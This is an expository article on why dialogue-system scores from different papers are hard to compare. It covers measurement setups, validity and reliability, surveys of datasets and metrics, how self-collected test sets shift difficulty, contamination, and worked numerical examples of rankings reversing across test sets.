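# Why dialogue system papers cannot be compared fairly when each uses its own dataset and metric

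## What must be held constant to compare two dialogue systems

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Examples include Siri, Google Assistant, Amazon's Alexa and the customer service chatbots that many companies use. Most people consider ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, to be the first. Researchers who publish a new system usually report its score beside those of earlier systems as evidence that the new one is better. The strength of that evidence depends on how each score was produced, and in dialogue research the scores often come from different test conversations, measures and judges.

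Most of the literature deals with two kinds of dialogue system. A task-oriented system helps a user complete a defined task. In an example from *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019), a user is looking for somewhere to eat, and the system asks what type of food. The user wants Italian near the museum, so the system names a restaurant called Roma and, on request, gives its price range and phone number. To do this, the system fills in a form (food: Italian, near: museum) and looks up an entry that matches. An open-domain system is for general conversation and has no fixed task. If a user says she has just moved to a new city and knows nobody there, the system might ask what brought her, sympathise, or suggest a running club, and it can't look up the right reply in a database.

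Task-oriented and open-domain systems also differ in what counts as good. A conversation with a restaurant system should ideally end quickly, while people who build open-domain systems generally want long conversations, so length can't be scored the same way for both. The two kinds of system are becoming less distinct. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) describes agents that move between tasks and small talk within one conversation, but the researchers still scored task handling, chat quality and the switches between them separately.

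### Why conversation is hard to score

In a dialogue from the test set used in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), a caller tells an emergency operator about a break-in, and the recorded reply asks when it happened. The operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or send someone. A metric that scores replies by their similarity to the recorded one will mark all of these down. The problem is smaller in translation, because a sentence has a fairly limited set of good translations. It is also smaller for task-oriented dialogue systems, because whether the user got a suitable restaurant is more or less a matter of fact.

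The other difficulty is that each reply changes what the user says next. Researchers often avoid this by giving the system the opening turns of a recorded conversation and scoring only its next reply. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) contains the objection that a fixed history hides the different paths a conversation can take, and *VoiceAgentEval* (2025) similarly criticizes testing task-oriented systems on static, pre-collected conversations.

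There is some evidence that testing single replies can miss differences that appear in live conversation. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, picked six published chatbots, each with a strong record on some conversational task, and had ten students hold 30-turn conversations with them. Two of the six, DukeNet and CEM, could produce reasonable single replies, but in live conversation the students gave them average ratings of 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 to 4.1 for the other four. The pilot had only about ten conversations per chatbot, but the gap is wide, and a test of single replies would probably have missed it.

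In live conversation, once two systems give different first replies, their users write different second messages, and from then on no turn in one conversation has an exact counterpart in the other. Finch and colleagues left turn-by-turn comparison of chatbots out of their main study for this reason. So it is hard to test every system on questions that are both identical and realistic.

### A score has four inputs

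*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) collects seven weighings of a fragment of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, ranging from 87.2 grams, the catalogue weight, to 92 grams. Most of the spread arose because conservators scraped off dirt and put the ring in acid in 1991, so the early weighings include material that is no longer there. The rest may come from the scales, since two models used in 2021 differed by more than half a gram. Comparing the catalogue weight with that of another ring listed at 88 grams would therefore require knowing how each figure was obtained.

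The same caution applies to programs. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a vocabulary for it, and Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, carried that vocabulary over to language technology. They list the object, the quantity to be measured, and then a series of conditions: the code, the training, the method and its implementation, the procedure, the test set, and who did the work. For dialogue one can fold this into four inputs and write a reported score as

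$$s = f(S, T, M, P)$$

Here S is the system, one exact version with its settings. T is the test set or, in a live test, whatever conversations the recruits had. M is the measure, such as the share of tasks completed or a rating of fluency. P is the protocol, the fixed scoring procedure that specifies who or what judges, what they see, and which scale they use.

Now take two systems, A and B, whose scores come from two papers. If the papers use different measures, say task completion in one and fluency in the other, there is nothing to subtract. If the measure has the same name in both, write E₁ and E₂ for the two setups, each a combination of test set, measure and protocol. Then

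$$f(A,E_1) - f(B,E_2) = [f(A,E_1) - f(B,E_1)] + [f(B,E_1) - f(B,E_2)]$$

When two papers test systems A and B under different setups, the difference between the reported scores is the sum of two parts. The first is the gap between A and B under A's setup, which is what the reader wants to know. The second is the difference between B's scores under the two setups. Only the sum can be calculated from the two papers. A reader can credit the difference to the systems if the setups are the same, which makes the second part zero, or if somebody has measured the second part. The most direct way to measure it is to run B under A's setup, which also produces the fair comparison.

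The second bracket is large enough to matter in practice, even when people try hard to eliminate it. Belz gathered eight scores for one program that grades language learners' essays. Four of them were either the original result or the first results of teams trying to match the original experiment as closely as they could, and they lie between 0.680 and 0.726 on a scale that ends at 1. One researcher ran the original code on the original test set in two computing environments and got 0.680 in one and 0.722 in the other. In many areas of language technology, an author could publish a gain of that size as progress.

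We can correct for a change of setup, as we would for a scale that reads two grams heavy, only if the change shifts every system's score by about the same amount. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) in effect tested this on versions of Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot. Under one protocol, raters chatted with a bot and at each turn chose between replies from two versions. Under another, they read two finished conversations side by side and chose between the speakers. Raters answered nearly the same question under both protocols, about which version sounded more human.

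| BlenderBot's opponent | Choosing at each turn | Choosing between whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before its training on dialogue data | 81% | 54% |
| The same model without a minimum reply length | 63% | 77% |

The figures are the share of choices that went to the standard BlenderBot. Moving from the first protocol to the second lowers its lead over one opponent by 27 points and raises its lead over the other by 14, so no single correction could reconcile the two protocols. The chatbots are long out of date, but the result depends mostly on what people notice when they read and when they talk, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't apply to newer systems.

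### Comparisons within a paper and between papers

In a within-paper comparison, the authors run all the systems themselves under one setup, while a between-paper comparison copies scores from several papers into one table. Tables often mix the two, with the new system's newly measured score at the bottom and copied scores above it.

Copying human ratings from an earlier paper is risky even when both papers use the same written protocol. When Smith and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate one chatbot at a time, the ratings depended heavily on the day, perhaps because the pool of workers changed, so the team had all four of its chatbots rated simultaneously. If a later paper compared a new chatbot against one of those ratings, part of the difference in scores could come from the day.

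A comparison within one paper shows only whether system A beat system B on one set of conversations, by one measure, under one protocol. It doesn't show whether A would win elsewhere, and it may not show why A won. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a review of 122 studies, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026) point out that authors who change several things at once in a new system cannot know which change produced the gain. They also warn about raters who always see the systems in the same order, or who know which one the researchers built. The comparison also depends on the authors having set up the rival system as carefully as their own.

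People most want answers that require comparing papers, such as which of the thirty systems published this year is best, or how far the field has come in five years. No single group runs all the systems involved, so any answer relies on scores from different groups and is reliable only to the extent that their setups match.

Researchers often compare systems from different papers by their margins over a shared baseline, an older system tested in both. This works only if the change of setup shifts every system's score by the same amount, and the BlenderBot figures are a counterexample to that assumption. So if A beat the baseline by ten points in one paper and C beat it by five in another, A is not necessarily better than C.

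When two groups using different test sets and raters both find system A ahead of system B, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. But the reader is then comparing the gap between A and B in each paper, not raw scores across papers. As a compromise, researchers can save old systems' conversations and ask new raters to judge them alongside conversations with the new system. Smith and colleagues cite consistent comparison with earlier work across several papers as an advantage of this method, though it may be harder to judge a conversation one took no part in.

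### Constructs, validity and reliability

The quality that a reported measure is supposed to capture, such as fluency or satisfaction, is called the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. To measure satisfaction, a researcher has to decide what it means, perhaps that the system met the user's expectations, and then find something countable to represent it, perhaps the answers to six survey questions.

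Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Braggaar and colleagues use an invented customer service conversation to show how it can fail. A customer wants to return some shoes. The chatbot misunderstands, asks the customer to rephrase, and finally hands the conversation to a human employee, who solves the problem. If the company then asks how satisfied the customer is, a good rating may be due entirely to the employee. Companies also count handovers, assuming that an effective chatbot needs few of them. But a customer who gives up and leaves is never handed over, so a chatbot that drives people away could look effective by that count.

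Validity can be tested, within limits, often by checking whether a measure agrees with people's judgements. The organisers of DSTC12, a 2025 dialogue competition, scored each team's automatic metric by how closely its ranking of conversations followed human ratings on up to ten qualities (*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, 2025). Finch and colleagues studied four chatbots and asked which measures predict how highly people rate a conversation they have just had. Displays of knowledge were a poor predictor, while violations of common sense were one of the strongest. Informativeness would therefore have been a poor stand-in for overall quality, at least for those chatbots.

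A measurement is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models as judges, borrows this idea, called test-retest reliability, from the social sciences. The usual check on human judgements of dialogue is to have a second person rate the same conversations. Finch and colleagues had 100 of their 400 conversations labelled twice, by different people. Agreement was mostly higher when raters answered yes or no about each reply (does the bot contradict something it said earlier?) than when they rated a quality such as consistency from 1 to 5.

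Belz and colleagues measure reliability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of repeated scores divided by their mean, with a correction for small samples. Zero means the scores were identical. In one of their cases, two teams had people rate the fluency of the same football report generator on the same test set, and the average ratings were 5.36 and 6.14. After the rating scale is shifted to start at zero, the coefficient is about 16 percent, compared with just under 4 percent for the essay grader's eight scores. Two scores give only a very rough estimate, but the fluency ratings here look much less consistent than the essay grader's.

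### A shared setup can be wrong for everyone

Using the same dataset and metric makes scores comparable, but it does not guarantee that they measure quality. Gupta and colleagues collected human ratings of 500 replies, some by programs and some by people, and compared them with BLEU-2, an automatic metric based on the words and word pairs that a reply shares with a reference response. With one reference per conversation, the rank correlation between metric and ratings was 0.025, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. With five references it rose to 0.208. The linear correlations were somewhat higher, at 0.18 and 0.29. If every laboratory used that test set with single references and BLEU-2, their scores would be repeatable and comparable, but the ranking of replies would have almost nothing to do with how appropriate people found them. Systems that rely on stock phrases such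 as "I don't know" might even score higher, because common words are more likely to match.

Human ratings usually come closer to measuring the intended quality but are harder to repeat. Braggaar and colleagues describe this trade-off between validity and reliability as frequent, and they consider neither useful without the other. Researchers who want both must have raters judge every system at the same time, under one protocol, and pay to have the older systems rated again whenever a new one appears.

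## How many datasets and measures published papers use

Several groups of researchers have counted the datasets or measures used in published papers, which gives some idea of how often two papers share a setup. Their samples are small or selective, and the most careful counts of dialogue papers stop in 2021.

### Nine papers, nine sources of data

Patlan, Tripathi and Korde (2021), in *A Review of Dialogue Systems*, complain that the field has no common datasets or metrics. They argue that without these, nobody can tell whether newer systems are better than older ones, and they would like a common leaderboard. Their evidence is a table of 11 systems from nine papers, listing the data and measures each paper used.

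Five of the nine papers used self-collected datasets. The other four used data from elsewhere, including film subtitles and Twitter conversations, and no two papers used the same source. Only three systems in the table share a dataset, and all three come from the same paper.

The measures overlap a little more. Five papers used human evaluation, four used BLEU, and two used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the replies in a test set. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine papers, 16 share at least one measure. But this count treats human evaluation as a single measure, and Patlan and colleagues point out that some researchers asked people to rank systems while others asked them to rate replies. Without human evaluation, only seven pairs share a measure. The paper on DL2R, a system that picks its reply from a stock of existing ones, shares no measure with any other paper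 because it used four that are standard in research on search engines.

One of the nine papers in the table, by Luong and colleagues, is about machine translation, and the "dataset" listed for it is another translation paper. Without it, the table has ten systems from eight papers, still with no shared source. Patlan and colleagues don't say how they chose the papers, which seem to be ones they had already described in their review. Two of the remaining eight papers are about task-oriented systems and six are about open-domain ones, so 12 of the 28 possible pairs of papers mix the two types. Nobody would expect the systems in such a pair, such as a restaurant assistant and a Twitter chatbot, to share a test set.

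Their conclusion that no fair method of comparison exists is also too strong. The same review describes a common dataset for the part of task-oriented systems that keeps track of what the user wants. One paper in the table, on a system called Mem2Seq, used three datasets that other researchers had already published.

Patlan and colleagues also accuse researchers of choosing weak baselines. That may well be common, but their example isn't evidence of it. They say that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* by Li and colleagues compared 2019 systems with 2015 baselines and called the result a win. Their own reference list dates that paper to 2016, so it can't include 2019 systems, and 2015 baselines would have been recent.

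### What 20 open-domain papers measured

Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, avoided mixing the two kinds of system by looking only at open-domain ones. They picked 20 papers by hand, all from 2018 or later and mostly from leading venues, and counted measures but not datasets.

The 20 papers used 11 automatic metrics. BLEU appears in 14 papers, a group of metrics that count distinct words and phrases in nine, and perplexity in seven. Five of the 11 metrics appear in only one paper each, and some of these suit only a particular kind of system. One, for example, scores how well a chatbot's replies fit a written description of its personality. The papers actually used somewhat more than 11 metrics, because Finch and Choi count BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 as one metric and group other families in the same way. The use of BLEU in 14 of the 20 papers is still a fairly high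 level of agreement, but its single-reference scores barely matched the human ranking of replies in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

Human ratings are less uniform. Sixteen papers report human ratings of named qualities. They use 21 names in total, 11 of which appear in only one paper each. Fluency appears in nine papers, and no other name appears in more than four.

Much of this variety is only in the names. Finch and Choi collected the definitions that the papers gave and found that relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic and sensibleness all came down to whether a reply fits the conversation so far. By merging names in this way they reduced the list to eight general qualities, plus two that make sense only for systems that draw on outside knowledge. Their groupings can also show how much more the papers overlap once the names no longer get in the way:

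| Quality | Names in the papers | Papers using the commonest name | Papers after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | fluency, readability, grammaticality, and consistency in one paper | 9 | 12 |
| Relevance | relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic, sensibleness | 3 | 10 |
| Informativeness | informativeness, specificity, diversity | 4 | 7 |

The counts are out of the 16 papers that named the qualities they asked about. Ten of them measured relevance by these definitions, but a reader going by names would find only three.

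Papers also sometimes use the same name for different qualities. One paper defined consistency as whether a reply is fluent and grammatical, while Finch and Choi use the word to mean that the system doesn't contradict what it has already revealed about itself. Informativeness meant new information in one paper, unique words in another, and full use of the available knowledge in a third. Counting names can therefore understate the variety of measures, as well as overstate it when papers use different names for the same quality.

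Some papers use different measures because their chatbots have different purposes, and those differences should stay. The researchers who asked about empathy had built a chatbot meant to listen with empathy, and those who asked about proactivity had built one that leads the conversation towards a goal. It would be odd to require either team to use the other's measure, and factual correctness has little meaning for a chatbot that doesn't try to pass on facts.

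Using the same names for measures wouldn't have made the scores comparable either. The nine papers that rated fluency used four different scales (0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10). Finch and Choi decided which measures to merge by reading their definitions, but they didn't test whether raters give a reply the same score when asked if it is "relevant" as when asked if it "makes sense".

### 109 constructs in 122 studies

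The review by Braggaar and colleagues is much larger and more systematic, and it covers task-oriented systems. They searched four databases in December 2021, found 3,800 records, and narrowed them to 122 studies from 1998 to 2021. In these they found 109 distinct constructs, 37 of which appear only once. Satisfaction and correctness each occur at least 20 times, quality and efficiency 16 times, and every other construct fewer than 15 times. Two papers picked at random from this sample would quite likely share no constructs.

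Papers measure many constructs with relatively few methods. Surveys and ratings appear in 81 papers, but researchers used them for 91 constructs and often wrote their own questions. Even when measuring the same construct, satisfaction, Kataoka and colleagues asked for a single rating from 0 to 5, while Eren used six statements, such as one about whether the service agent did what the customer expected. The BLEU formula stayed roughly the same across papers, but researchers used it to measure more than five constructs, including quality in a study by Yin and colleagues and fluency in one by Peng and colleagues.

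Some of the 109 constructs are certainly different. Designers of a health chatbot may care about patients' health, designers of a teaching system about what students learn, and a shop about whether customers come back. The largest group, with 37 constructs, concerns the user's experience, and another 31 constructs concern the text that the system produces. Within such groups, the constructs are not clearly separated. In one study, "quality of information" meant roughly what other researchers call correctness. In another, Duggenpudi and colleagues used a single question to ask users how "relevant/correct" an answer was.

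Braggaar and colleagues did not merge their 109 constructs, and they list whether a smaller set is possible as an open question. Finch and Choi reduced 21 names to ten qualities, including two for knowledge-based systems. Merging the 109 constructs at the same rate would still leave about 50, though nobody has checked this.

The researchers' selection of studies probably makes the field look more varied than it was. They left out papers that used only BLEU or only F-scores (a standard accuracy measure for classification), because such papers rarely discuss evaluation. This removed just 15 papers in the main round of screening, too few to matter much. But the same round removed another 167 for dealing with a technical element of a system, and many of those may have used standard metrics. The sample also covers 23 years, so part of the variety is change over time.

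Selecting the papers also involved some judgement. A second person screened 64 of them and disagreed with the first on 13, giving a kappa of 0.491, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two settled their disagreements and clarified the rules, but another team could have chosen a somewhat different set of 122 papers. The researchers noted which dataset each study used, but their published results are about constructs and measures, so the review can't settle whether each paper uses its own dataset.

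### Papers that share a dataset but not a measure

In *Towards Evaluation of Multi-party Dialogue Systems*, Mahajan, Santhanam and Shaikh (2022) started from more than 338 papers on conversations with several participants and kept 15. Two of these, published in 2020 by Wang and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, tested systems on the same task with the same data, from the dialogue competition DSTC-8. In this task, a system receives a group conversation and has to pick the next message from a list of candidates.

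Both papers reported recall, which is the share of cases in which the right message is among the system's top choices. With one right message among *n* candidates and *k* choices, guessing succeeds in

$$\text{Recall}_n@k = \frac{k}{n}$$

of cases. So a system that guesses scores 50% when it makes one choice from two candidates, 10% when it makes one from ten, and 1% when it makes one from a hundred. Wang and colleagues apparently used 100 candidates, while Gu and colleagues reported results for two and for ten. Their results on the DSTC-8 data therefore had no figure in common. On another dataset, of Ubuntu technical support chats, both reported the same three versions of recall, and there a reader can compare them.

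A third paper from that year, by Jia and colleagues, also used the DSTC-8 data but reported "hits@k", which is nearly the same as recall, with 100 candidates. Its results are probably comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, although the measures have different names. When the published figures don't match, a reader could in principle rerun the systems, but only about half of the 15 papers had public code.

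### Since large language models

Most of these systems predate the large language models behind current assistants. Evaluation may have become more uniform if newer assistants are built on similar models, but no published survey seems to have repeated the earlier counts for multi-turn assistants built on these models. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers such assistants, but it aims to classify what researchers evaluate and how, not to count how many papers use each dataset or measure. Its sample size is also unclear, since it reports nearly 250 sources, 276 papers and about 200 papers in different places.

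The closest thing to a full count comes from a neighbouring field, systems that back up the text they write with sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) covers 134 papers and lists 231 different datasets and 300 metrics, or about 1.7 datasets and 2.2 metrics per paper. A field with settled standards would need far fewer than one of each per paper. The researchers sorted the metrics into seven dimensions, with an average of more than 40 in each, so differences in purpose can't explain most of the variety. They may explain more of the variety in datasets, since a system that cites legal cases needs different test material from one that cites medical papers.

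There are two small reviews of dialogue systems, both on health chatbots. One of them, *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 studies, nearly all from 2023 or later. Eighteen used quantitative language metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE (another word-overlap metric) or perplexity, and 13 used qualitative assessment, such as expert scoring against a rubric. So researchers still use the old metrics on newer systems, even in counselling, where there are many good ways to answer someone in distress.

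Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026), in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, found only eight studies that met their criteria. The measures varied widely and included the quality of replies, patients' psychological state and their experience of using the chatbot. Some of this variation reflects different purposes, since three of the chatbots were mainly for emotional support and three for information. But all eight studies used chatbots meant to hold conversations over several turns, and none tested whether the chatbot kept track of the conversation.

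Many papers on how assistants remember long conversations, by contrast, do use the same dataset, LoCoMo. *SmartSearch* (2026) lists how they still differ. Some score all 50 conversations, while others score only ten or five. They report exact matches, fuzzy matches, F1 scores, yes-or-no verdicts or graded ratings, sometimes without specifying which. The model used as a judge may be GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo or an open-source model.

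If only the verdicts and ratings need a judge, these options allow 33 possible setups on one dataset. The list doesn't show how many papers chose each option, but it suggests that with a common dataset, much of the variety has moved into the protocol. *SmartSearch* addresses this by reporting its own LoCoMo results under two earlier protocols. On a second dataset, it uses the same answering model, judge and prompt for every system.

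## What a self-collected dataset does to a score

Authors who collect their own test conversations also set the difficulty of the test, usually without intending to. This happens in several steps, so two teams trying to measure the same ability can easily build tests on which the same system would get very different scores.

### How each step sets the difficulty

Building a dataset starts with choosing a source, and that choice can change a system's score. For *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, Soltani and Boulianne (2026) built two French test sets for voice systems. One uses telephone calls that Canadians made in 1996, mostly to friends and family. The other uses hotel and tourist enquiries in which a hidden human operator posed as the machine. One task checks whether a system stays quiet when the user merely pauses. PersonaPlex, a recent voice model, broke in on 45% of the pauses in the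 telephone calls and 23% of those in the enquiries. The people in the recordings did so on 19% and 4%, so the enquiries seem to be easier even for humans. But another model, Freeze-Omni, broke in on 54% of the pauses in both, so the source didn't affect every system equally.

A dataset's topics affect the score because systems know some subjects better than others. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) uses a classifier to sort the questions in public language model tests by subject. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, but more than half of those in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. People use both to summarise general ability. In MMLU's Korean counterpart, 76% of the questions cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

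If people produce the conversations, their instructions matter too. Deriu and colleagues describe a 2010 laboratory study in which 36 people received set scenarios and guidance from a supervisor. Someone who reads a goal off a card probably states it more completely, and changes their mind less often, than a real customer. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *STREAM* that crowdworkers playing sales consultants don't know the trade well enough, so their conversations lack things like persuasion and objection handling.

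Language models now write some tests, and a test's difficulty depends on which model wrote it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) generated five tests for airline customer service agents and five for retail agents, changing only the model that did most of the writing. Stronger models wrote more requests that company policy forbids, such as removing a passenger from a booking when the rules allow changes only to passengers' details. Some of the answer keys also included forbidden actions, so an agent could lose marks for following the rules. Koren and colleagues used language models to judge the tests and didn't run any agents on them, so the size of the effect on agents' scores is unknown.

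Next, the team discards some of the material. Soltani and Boulianne ranked candidate samples by how clearly each represented the situation they wanted to test, capped the number per task, and kept 26% of those from the telephone calls and 41% of those from the enquiries. Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *M3-DuplexBench*, found that some of their English recordings were noisy, so they rated the sound quality automatically and put about an hour of the cleanest conversations in the test set. Unclear samples are hard to mark, so both choices are sensible. But clean samples are probably easier than what a system handles in use, and a team that kept the noisy ones would probably report lower scores.

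Researchers also sometimes shorten existing tests. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) cuts one test from 4,501 dialogues to 1,003 while preserving the mix of dialogue types, and a pilot found no significant effect on the scores. *D2* (2026), on voice models, reports results on the first 200 samples of each part of a test, but those samples may not represent the rest.

The last step is to divide the data into a training set and a test set. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) gives an older example, from outside dialogue, of how this division can affect scores. In the SCAN dataset, a model has to translate simple commands, such as "turn left after jump twice", into sequences of actions. When the data were divided randomly, five of the six kinds of model tested scored about 95% or more. In another division, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, and the test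 commands combine it with other words. T5, which had come fifth on the random division, still scored 95% on this one, while none of the other five models reached 1%.

### How the weaker system can look 11 points better

Here is an invented example. System A succeeds on 85% of easy requests and 45% of hard ones, and system B succeeds on 90% and 50%. B is therefore five points better on both. But A's authors happened to collect a test set in which 90% of the requests are easy, while only 50% of the requests in B's test set are easy. If *p* is the share of easy requests, and *e* and *h* are a system's success rates on easy and hard ones, its score is

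$$s = p\,e + (1-p)\,h$$

| | A's test set (90% easy) | B's test set (50% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 81% | 65% |
| System B | 86% | 70% |

The two papers would report 81% for A and 70% for B, so the weaker system looks 11 points better. A scores 5 points lower than B when both are tested on A's test set, but B scores 16 points lower on its own test set than on A's, which turns A's 5-point deficit into an 11-point lead.

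Both systems score 40 points lower on hard requests than on easy ones, so raising the share of easy requests by ten percentage points adds four points to the score. B leads by only five points, so A will appear to overtake it once A's test set has over 12.5 percentage points more easy requests than B's. A reader would have trouble spotting this, because authors don't always report the share of easy requests, and two teams may disagree about what counts as easy.

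Any shared test set would put B ahead of A, because B is better at both kinds of request. But the ranking can depend on the test set when each system is better at a different kind. Suppose system C succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. C then beats B on A's test set, by 89.5% to 86%, and loses on B's, by 67.5% to 70%. The two tie when two-thirds of the requests are easy, and C wins when the share is higher. Even in a fair comparison, which of B and C is better depends on what users will ask for.

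Real data shows a similar effect, though for questions, not conversations. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* drew repeated tests of 1,000 questions from one pool in four ways, which gave different mixes of subjects, and ran 15 models on them. On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points across the four mixes in English and by almost 5 in Korean. Among pairs of models whose overall English scores were within five points of each other, the median gap was only 1.2 points, and 29.5% of the pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports.

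### Test sets that nobody else can check

A reader can fill in the missing cells of the table by running B on A's test set, but only if that test set is public. Partial release can be enough. Soltani and Boulianne couldn't share the French recordings, so they published their annotations and preparation scripts, and anyone who obtains the recordings from the official distributors can rebuild the test. If nothing is public, the reader can't measure the test's difficulty or look for mistakes in it.

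Authors who control both the system and the test can adjust them to fit each other. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, call this "rigging the lottery" and describe it in recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where researchers had few accepted benchmarks (shared tests with fixed scoring rules). It needn't involve dishonesty. Suppose a team tests its booking system on 100 requests and it fails 30. The team reviews the failures, decides that ten of those requests were unfairly vague, and deletes them. The score rises from 70% to 78%, although the system hasn't changed. Some of the requests it got right may have been equally vague, but the team didn't review those.

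Public tests bring a different risk, because a system may have been trained on them. If it normally succeeds on 60% of requests but has memorized the answers to 20% of the test, it will score 68%. Overlap can also arise by accident, when a test and a training set draw on the same recordings. Fukuda and colleagues took their English chat audio from CANDOR, a large collection of recorded video calls. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, list CANDOR among the collections that developers have used, or plausibly could use, for training. There is no evidence that any model Fukuda and colleagues tested had been trained on the test conversations. But Lu and colleagues also find that companies generally don't disclose what conversations they train on, so outsiders often can't rule this out for commercial systems. MultiWOZ, the best-known collection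 of task-oriented dialogues, has some overlap between its own training and test data.

### Experiments in which the ranking changed

Two older studies from wider machine learning tested directly whether the choice of data changes the order of systems. In one, Sun and colleagues compared six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets, all meant to test whether a model can understand new combinations of familiar parts. The average rank correlation between splits was 0.22, so two splits typically agreed on the order of about nine of the 15 pairs of models, where chance would give seven or eight. Some of the disagreement is noise from training, but repeating the training on the same split gave an average correlation of 0.76, or about 13 pairs. Agreement was better between datasets written by people (0.54) than between datasets generated by programs (0.22), which is some reason for caution about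 generated dialogue tests.

Dehghani and colleagues compared the scores of more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks. When they ranked the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. Most of the models were variants of one basic design and probably close in ability, so their order changes easily. But published gains are often small too, so the result applies to many real comparisons.

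The models in both studies are now very old, but the same thing happens with recent dialogue systems. *UniDial-EvalKit* tested nine language models on seven multi-turn test sets with one toolkit. GLM-5 came first on LoCoMo, which tests memory for long conversations, and last on Multi-IF, which tests whether a model follows instructions over several turns. GPT-5.4 came first on Multi-IF and seventh on LoCoMo. Some reordering is expected because the two test sets measure different abilities, but the protocol may have added to it. Both tests limited replies to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), and the four lowest scores on Multi-IF all belong to models that reason at length before answering, which may have reached the limit before they finished.

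Fukuda and colleagues used the same measure on two test sets, which makes their evidence stronger. They timed how long voice models take to stop talking when the user interrupts. In casual conversation, Moshi took 1.03 seconds and PersonaPlex 2.06. When the user was asking a series of factual questions, Moshi took 2.26 seconds and PersonaPlex 1.28. The gaps are well outside the margins of error, so two papers that each used one of these test sets would have reached opposite conclusions about which model stops faster. The topic may not be the cause, since the casual conversations are real recordings, while the questions are synthetic speech with artificial interruptions.

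Soltani and Boulianne found a less certain reversal when they played systems speech during which a listener might say "uh-huh" but shouldn't take over. On the English test, Freeze-Omni wrongly took over 65% of the time and PersonaPlex 26%. On the French telephone calls, the figures were 24% and 49%, but the French test has only 37 such samples and the margins of error overlap. Soltani and Boulianne conclude that most measures of timing behave similarly in the two languages.

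*CompanionBench* (2026), however, found almost the same ranking of 28 systems in Chinese and in English (a correlation of 0.951). It tested each system in conversation with 500 simulated users who want emotional companionship, and the ranking was fairly stable across groups of users and scenarios. But the scores of 22 systems shifted significantly between languages. So when one team builds several tests in the same way, the order of the systems may well stay the same even if the scores change. This doesn't help someone compare two papers that each tested a different system, because they have only the scores to compare.

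### Why researchers still collect new data

Researchers still need to make new datasets, because many languages have no suitable test and translating an English one often doesn't work. *IndicFDB* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents in ten languages spoken in India, explains that programs for transcribing speech, timing words and judging replies work better in some of these languages than in others. In French, listeners show attention with words such as *ouais* and *d'accord*, which have no exact English equivalents. Fukuda and colleagues knew of no earlier benchmark that could automatically test voice systems of this kind in Japanese.

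New abilities also need new tests, since a test with strict turn-taking can't show how a system handles interruptions. In commercial settings, Xue and colleagues cite the cost of expert annotation, privacy and business restrictions on real service conversations, and the age of public data. They built their dataset from live streams and short videos in which sellers answer viewers' questions. One of its dialogues couldn't appear in a dataset from a few years ago, because the customer asks whether to buy a discounted 2025 car or wait for the 2026 model.

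Leaks and saturation are also good reasons to build a new test. A high score proves little once the test has entered training data, and a test can't separate systems once most of them do well on it. On MT-Bench-101, one of the sets in *UniDial-EvalKit*, eight of the nine models scored between 89% and 94%. A new test solves both problems for a while. It may leak too if it is released, but if it stays private, nobody else can check it or run another system on it.

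A new dataset harms comparison mostly when nothing links it to earlier work. Soltani and Boulianne provided a link by running Freeze-Omni and PersonaPlex on the original English test before running them on French. They confirmed that the English results were generally consistent with the published ones, so readers can see how much each score changed with the test set.

### Full-duplex voice systems

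All of this is now happening at once with full-duplex voice systems, which can listen while they speak. Lu and colleagues count more than a dozen that appeared within two years of OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o in May 2024. The benchmarks have multiplied too. These are the main ones in their survey, apart from the HumDial challenge, a public competition:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
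| Talking Turns | Whether a system speaks and pauses when people would, as judged by a model trained on human telephone calls |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1 | Pauses, short acknowledgements, ends of turns and interruptions, in single recorded turns |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 | Overlapping speech: interruptions, acknowledgements, talk between the user and someone else, and background voices |
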